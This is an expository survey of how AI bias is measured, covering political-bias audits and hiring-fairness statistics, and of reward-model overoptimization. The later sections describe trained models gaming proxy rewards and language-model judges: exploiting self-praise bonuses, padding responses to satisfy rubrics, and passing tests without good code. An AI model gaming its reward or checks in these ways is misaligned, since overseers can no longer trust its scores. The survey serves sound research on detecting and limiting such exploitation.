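Some researchers record whichever option letter has the highest probability as the model's first token, instead of letting the model write an answer. Suppose a model would start with "Sure" 90% of the time, "C" 3% of the time and "A" 1% of the time. First-token scoring records C, even if the model's usual reply is "Sure, my answer is A".

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token scoring with written answers on 414 opinion questions and six open models, shuffling the options ten times. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagreed up to 66.2% of the time, partly because the model often refused to answer in its text. The rate fell to 13.3% for the 70B version. Adding an example to the prompt that ended in "Answer: C" made first-token scoring pick C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the model's written answers were spread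 more evenly.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, first-token scoring lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.0% to 34.9% but Mixtral's only from 66.3% to 65.9%, and the ranking of all six models stayed the same. The method is less reliable for opinion questions, which have no correct answer and where a refusal may be the most informative result.

Restricting a model to a list of options is sometimes appropriate. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight ways of getting models to predict how particular people had answered political surveys. They changed the order and labels of the options and measured how consistent the predictions were, using a version of kappa for several sets of labels. For the larger models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scoring, 0.74 when software allowed only valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified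 its own text. Reading the first token caused more instability than the fixed list did. The people surveyed had also chosen from a list, so a forced choice is better suited to predicting their answers than to measuring what a model tells its users.

### Tests on newer models

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on political topics in three countries. They wrote questions slanted in opposite directions and measured how far a model's stance followed the slant on a five-point scale. It moved in the expected direction for every model, in multiple choice and in free text. The size of the shift was less consistent. For the three closed models, slanted premises had these effects:

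| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.92 points | 0.70 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.71 points | 1.18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.34 points | 1.79 points |

Luna is the most easily swayed model in the first column and the least in the second. Across all ten models, Kendall's tau between the two formats is −0.40, calculated from the published effects. But the questions differed between formats. In multiple choice, models were asked whether they agreed that immigration depresses wages, while the free-text prompt assumed that it does and asked them to explain how.

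In another part of the study, the slant came only from loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", and the question was the same in both formats. Tau there is 0.62, so most of the disagreement over premises probably comes from the questions rather than the answer format.

A model's political lean can also be consistent across tests but depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. On the 500 most partisan questions of one survey, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, although the models had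 less room to move in that direction. These audits therefore support claims about how models answer an anonymous questioner, but not about what a conservative user will read.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may also fail to predict its concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. Eight leading models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed most with center and center-right parties on the referendums. The direction of the shift is clearer than its size, because the questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums only yes or no.

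Part of the referendum result reflects a general tendency to vote no rather than a left or right leaning. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that always votes no will agree with each party exactly as often as that party recommends a no. An agreement score can therefore make a tendency to vote no look like an ideology, much as the Political Compass Test can with a tendency to agree.

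### OpenAI's and Anthropic's audits

In late 2025, two developers published political-bias audits based on free text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without a good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

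OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on political bias than their predecessors. The predecessors' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% drop is at most about 0.04 points. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

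Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared each model's responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as essays supporting Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

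In the same audit, the models rank differently by how often their responses acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 ranked highest at 46%, while Llama 4 was at 31% and Gemini was lower. Neither ranking is wrong, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

The two companies' rankings can't be compared, because OpenAI tested only its own models and GPT-5 is the only family in both audits. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 without a system prompt but gave the Claude models one with instructions to be even-handed. Even with the same models and settings, the rankings could differ. A model that amplifies the anger of liberal and conservative users equally could pass Anthropic's test but would do badly on OpenAI's. Because OpenAI's test evaluates one response at a time, it could miss that a model writes a thorough essay for one side and a thinner one for the other, which Anthropic's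 test could catch.

The companies also checked their graders differently. OpenAI used reference responses to refine its grader but published no rate of agreement with people. Anthropic reported that GPT-5 and its Claude grader agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. If both graders passed about 90% of pairs, that corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response was polite but evasive, while Claude failed them, so Llama's 66% depends partly on how strict the grader is.

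Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had people do the rating. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on political issues and for their approval of AI responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages over 20 issues for some of the responses:

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
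| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default response had the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, so an auditor who reported only the gap would rank it first, even though both sides preferred Claude's. Stray and colleagues therefore define the neutral response in two steps. They first rule out any response if another could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They then choose the remaining response with the smallest gap.

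### Ratios and differences in hiring

Auditors of hiring software often compare selection rates, the shares of applicants from each group who advance. They can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other, and the two methods can disagree about which employer has a problem:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.50 |
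| Employer B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |

Under the four-fifths rule in US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of adverse impact. This rule flags only employer A, whereas a limit of five percentage points on the difference would flag only employer B.

Suppose employer A selects 20 of 1,000 applicants from group 1 and 10 of 1,000 from group 2, while employer B selects 600 and 500. Employer B has the larger difference in selection rates, at 10 percentage points compared with 1. Employer A has the worse ratio, because an applicant from group 2 has half the chance of one from group 1, compared with five-sixths at employer B. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. For rejections, the differences are still 1 and 10 points, but group 1's rejection rate divided by group 2's is 0.99 at employer A and 0.80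 at employer B, so employer B looks worse on both measures.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) contains a real case like employer B's. In data from the assessment company pymetrics, the selection rate was 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference is 5.8 percentage points. The guidance also requires a disparity to be statistically significant, which is harder to show at low selection rates. An audit would need about 2,300 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting employer A's gap, but about 390 for employer B's.

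Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 14 models pairs of résumés that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. For each of 24,024 pairs, the model said whether to call each candidate back. Only the pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap, so an auditor can also ask how lopsided those pairs are. The last column here follows from the published gaps and counts:

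| Model | Gap in callback rates | Pairs with different answers | Pairs favoring one group per pair favoring the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points, favoring White names | 1,396 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 points, favoring Black names | 3,643 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 points, favoring Black names | 547 | 1.8 |

Llama has the largest gap but the least lopsided pairs, because changing the name changed its answer much more often in both directions. The gap shows an employer how many callbacks are at stake. The last column measures how consistently the model favors one group when the name makes a difference.

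Neither measure determines the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If GPT-3.5-turbo called back 80% of candidates with White names, a gap of 2.12 points would give a ratio of 0.97. If it called back 10%, the ratio would be 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8. A 2004 field experiment with human employers found a gap of 3.2 points, which amounted to 50% more callbacks for White names because callbacks were rare.

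The direction of bias is the same under each of these measures. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, two of them only weakly. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Opposite biases that cancel

An average gap near zero can mean that a model treats groups alike or that it favors different groups in different cases. Suppose a screening model favors men by 10 points in 500 warehouse jobs and women by 10 points in 500 care jobs. The average gap is zero, although the model is biased in all 1,000 jobs.

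Grok's nearly equal approval from the liberal and conservative sides in the study by Stray and colleagues is partly the result of averaging opposite preferences. The liberal side preferred its responses on abortion and universal basic income, while the conservative side preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap for four newer models, but each model still gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may reflect arbitrary reactions to particular names.

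One remedy is to average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, which gives 10 points in the example with warehouse and care jobs. But this statistic is never negative, so random error alone makes it larger than zero. If a model had no bias and each job category's gap had a standard error of 3 points, the average size would still be about 2.4 points. An auditor should compare the result with what chance would produce, or report the gap for each category with its margin of error.

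### Short bias tests and longer outputs

Résumé audits at least resemble a task that companies give to models, but many bias benchmarks use short, artificial questions. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks predict gender bias in longer texts. In one short test, a model read a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and had to identify who "she" was. Another compared the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". For the longer texts, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, all about people in particular occupations.

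The model that was least biased on the short tests was also the least biased in the longer texts no more often than chance, which is one time in seven for seven models. Bias in each of the three kinds of longer text was also largely uncorrelated with bias in the others, so even a realistic test may not predict bias in a different use.

Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The study does show that a company can't assume the model that scores best on a short benchmark will write the least stereotyped stories, so the company should test models on the kind of text they will produce.

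### Disputes that better measurement can't settle

An auditor can tell a disagreement about measurement from one about values by asking whether it would remain with unlimited data and a perfect judge. Whether a first-token score matches the written answer and whether a short benchmark predicts bias in stories are both questions of measurement, because more evidence can answer them.

The choice between ratios and differences is partly a question of values. Employers A and B would still disagree about which of them is less fair even if everyone knew their selection rates exactly. The choice between treating identical applicants alike and selecting similar shares of each group also depends partly on values. Suppose a screener ignores names and selects everyone with a degree, which 60% of one group and 40% of another have. An audit with paired résumés would find no gap. The screener would fail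 the four-fifths rule, because the ratio is 0.67, and the employer would then have to show that the job requires a degree.

People have similar disputes about neutrality. OpenAI penalizes a model for giving political opinions as its own, but one participant in the study by Stray and colleagues praised Grok for stating its answer directly. Another objected to a balanced response about school vouchers because they thought only one side was acceptable. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for a balanced response than for one that took their side. A more accurate grader could measure that loss more precisely, but it couldn't determine whether neutrality justifies it.

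## Reward model scores under optimization

In the cases so far, auditors used a statistic only to describe a model's behavior. Developers also use such statistics to train models or choose among their outputs, and a statistic used this way can stop tracking the behavior it was meant to measure. Researchers have studied this most closely in reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer.

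To build one, a developer shows people pairs of responses to the same request and records their choices. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of responses A and B into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. Training reduces the average of −ln(predicted chance of the choice the person made). When A leads by two points, this loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

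Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the language model itself so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and then maximizes

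average reward − λ × KL divergence.

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new model, of ln(new probability / old probability). It is zero if the model responds exactly as before. λ sets the size of the penalty.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a model is optimized for a reward model's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

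At first, both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, these curves fit the results:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the slope of the gold score is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

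The divergence for best-of-*n* depends only on *n*. A response that outscores a share *u* of the model's usual responses is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely under best-of-*n* as in a single draw. The divergence is the average log of this ratio, which equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6, and *d* is 1.9.

The table uses the best-of-*n* curve with invented constants, α = 1 for both scores, β = 0.25 for the gold score and β = 0.05 for the proxy score:

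| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the proxy column would keep going. With these constants, the best choice is about 150 responses.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000. The curve for the proxy score was harder to fit. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence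 than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so the same value of *d* doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

The main limitation is the gold model, because the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels. People's labels can also depart from what they want, for instance when a response only looks correct. However, the shape of the curve has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

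Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so further gains required many times more data. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit about as well. Their theory also implies that the divergence a developer can safely use grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because the divergence of best-of-*n* is close to ln *n* − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

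### Why selection favors the proxy's errors

A proxy score is the true quality of a response plus an error. Choosing the highest score favors responses that are good and also responses whose error happens to be large and positive. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of the proxy gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

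Suppose both variances are 1. The response with the highest proxy score out of 100 then scores about 3.5 points above average on the proxy, but its quality is only about 1.8 points above average. Under these assumptions, selecting from more responses never makes quality worse.

The falling gold score therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimization will produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This is called extremal Goodhart in the usual classification of Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"), while selection for random error is called regressional Goodhart. The classification also includes causal Goodhart, where raising something correlated with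 quality does not raise quality, and adversarial Goodhart, where the model deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

The damage also depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

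Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average reward by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, so a KL penalty would do little to prevent this change. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, errors above 1,000 would be so rare that the same change would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

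When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result, that quality can rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed. They found that scores from two open reward models were consistent with light tails, and an automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. But they expect errors and quality to be related in practice, and their proof that the bad outcome exists does not show that training would reach it.

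### Ranking reward models by accuracy

Benchmarks such as RewardBench rank reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy weights all pairs equally, whereas optimization selects for the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 equally likely responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A user would receive the worst response about 1% of the time with best-of-10 selection and about 63% of the time with best-of-1,000.

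Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. Kendall's tau between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the optimized responses was 0.66 for best-of-*n* and 0.47 for reinforcement learning. Assuming no ties, accuracy put about 17% of the pairs of proxies in the wrong order for best-of-*n* and 27% for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

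The choice of test pairs also mattered. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response in each pair was among the very best. For best-of-*n*, which changes responses less, accuracy was more predictive when the preferred response was of middling quality.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. This is harmless for best-of-*n*, where only the order of the scores determines which response is chosen, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the responses a language model is likely to write therefore provides little training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then slow, however accurate the reward model is.

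They demonstrated this with a perfectly accurate reward model, which they made by compressing the differences between their gold model's scores. A language model trained on it improved more slowly than one trained on proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold score after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

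The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed reward model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate models are usually harder to exploit when training runs longer. But in a further experiment with public reward models, the best one depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

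*RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that some reward models with high benchmark scores did well in best-of-*n* selection but lagged in reinforcement learning. These reward models had been built from a different language model than the one being trained, or on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. This is consistent with developers having started to optimize for the benchmark, but it doesn't establish the cause.

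In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The language models trained on them both earned steadily higher rewards, but one kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes counting only the ranking errors that would harm training. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The most reliable way to test a reward model is still to train a language model on it and evaluate the result without using the reward model's scores, although this takes a lot of compute.

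### Rubrics and judges as rewards

Many developers now compute reward using a language-model judge and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each request. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

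When the model was trained with the weak judge, its training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

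The rubrics were a second source of error. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when comparing responses without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The model had learned to include more of everything. More accurate grading can't correct this, because the rubric score estimates the wrong quantity.

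These rewards also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe but evidently does not prevent ordinary exploitation.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for responses that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the reward rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, so a short trial run can miss it. It began earlier when the feature the bias rewarded was already common in good responses.

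A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether a model will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges and found that models exploited the more accurate one more often during training. A flaw matters only if the model sometimes writes the kind of response that the judge wrongly accepts. The researchers therefore multiplied the judge's false-positive rate for each kind of bad response by how often the untrained model wrote it. The kind with the highest product spread first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the false-positive rate alone identified the first to spread in only six. They had made the wrongly accepted responses more common before training. Without that change, the small model they studied did not find the flaws within 300 steps.

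### Audit statistics as targets

The same problems arise when a developer trains or selects a model on a figure from an audit. Selection alone can cause them. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true misconduct rate of 5%, tests each on 200 transcripts and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. That rate will average about 2.4%, although the released version is no better than the others. Retesting it on new transcripts would give about 5% on average. But if it had the lowest rate because the judge overlooks its style of misconduct, new transcripts graded by the same judge would repeat the error.

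Training can also change the judge's error rates, which makes earlier human labels misleading. Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The measured rate is 42%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true 40%. The developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts. The share of good responses stays at 40%, but the model learns to write bad responses that the judge accepts 40% of the time instead of 10%. The measured rate rises to 60%, and a correction with the old error rates gives 62.5%. The auditor would report a false gain of 22.5 points, and would need human labels for the trained model's responses to find the mistake.

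This matters most for claims about trends. If a company trains each release to score well on a published safety benchmark, a falling failure rate may reflect better behavior, better adaptation to the benchmark's judge, or both. The same applies to coding agents trained to pass tests, since code can pass tests without being good. An auditor should ask which scores the developer used in training and in choosing the final version, and base the audit on different ones.

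### Held-out judges, ensembles and early stopping

The simplest safeguard is a judge that played no part in training. Such a judge exposed the weak judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it can share the training judge's preferences. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on instruction-following with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while one trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. An auditor who used only Arena-Hard would have missed the harm to instruction-following. A held-out judge also stops being independent once developers use its scores to choose which version to release.

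Ensembles combine several reward models or judges so that their errors partly cancel. With one judge, and quality and error variances of 1, half of the gain from selection is real. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the real share to 80%. If half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them, four judges raise the real share to 62%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 67%.

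Shared errors are common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because their members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt about some kind of answer, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that using several judges together doesn't prevent this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that combining scores cautiously instead of averaging them can help substantially, especially when the training labels are noisy.

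*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the reward instead of adding judges. Its method ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same few criteria every time. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and hardly lowered the score on the full rubric. The method can't supply criteria missing from the rubric.

Developers can also stop training before the true score falls. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had only the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Knowing when to stop is harder, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true score peaks.

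Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write them with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric's demands. In each of the four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score was still rising at or near the end. However, they ran each setup only once, and the measure tracks a panel that grades by the rubric. It would not have shown that the same panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.
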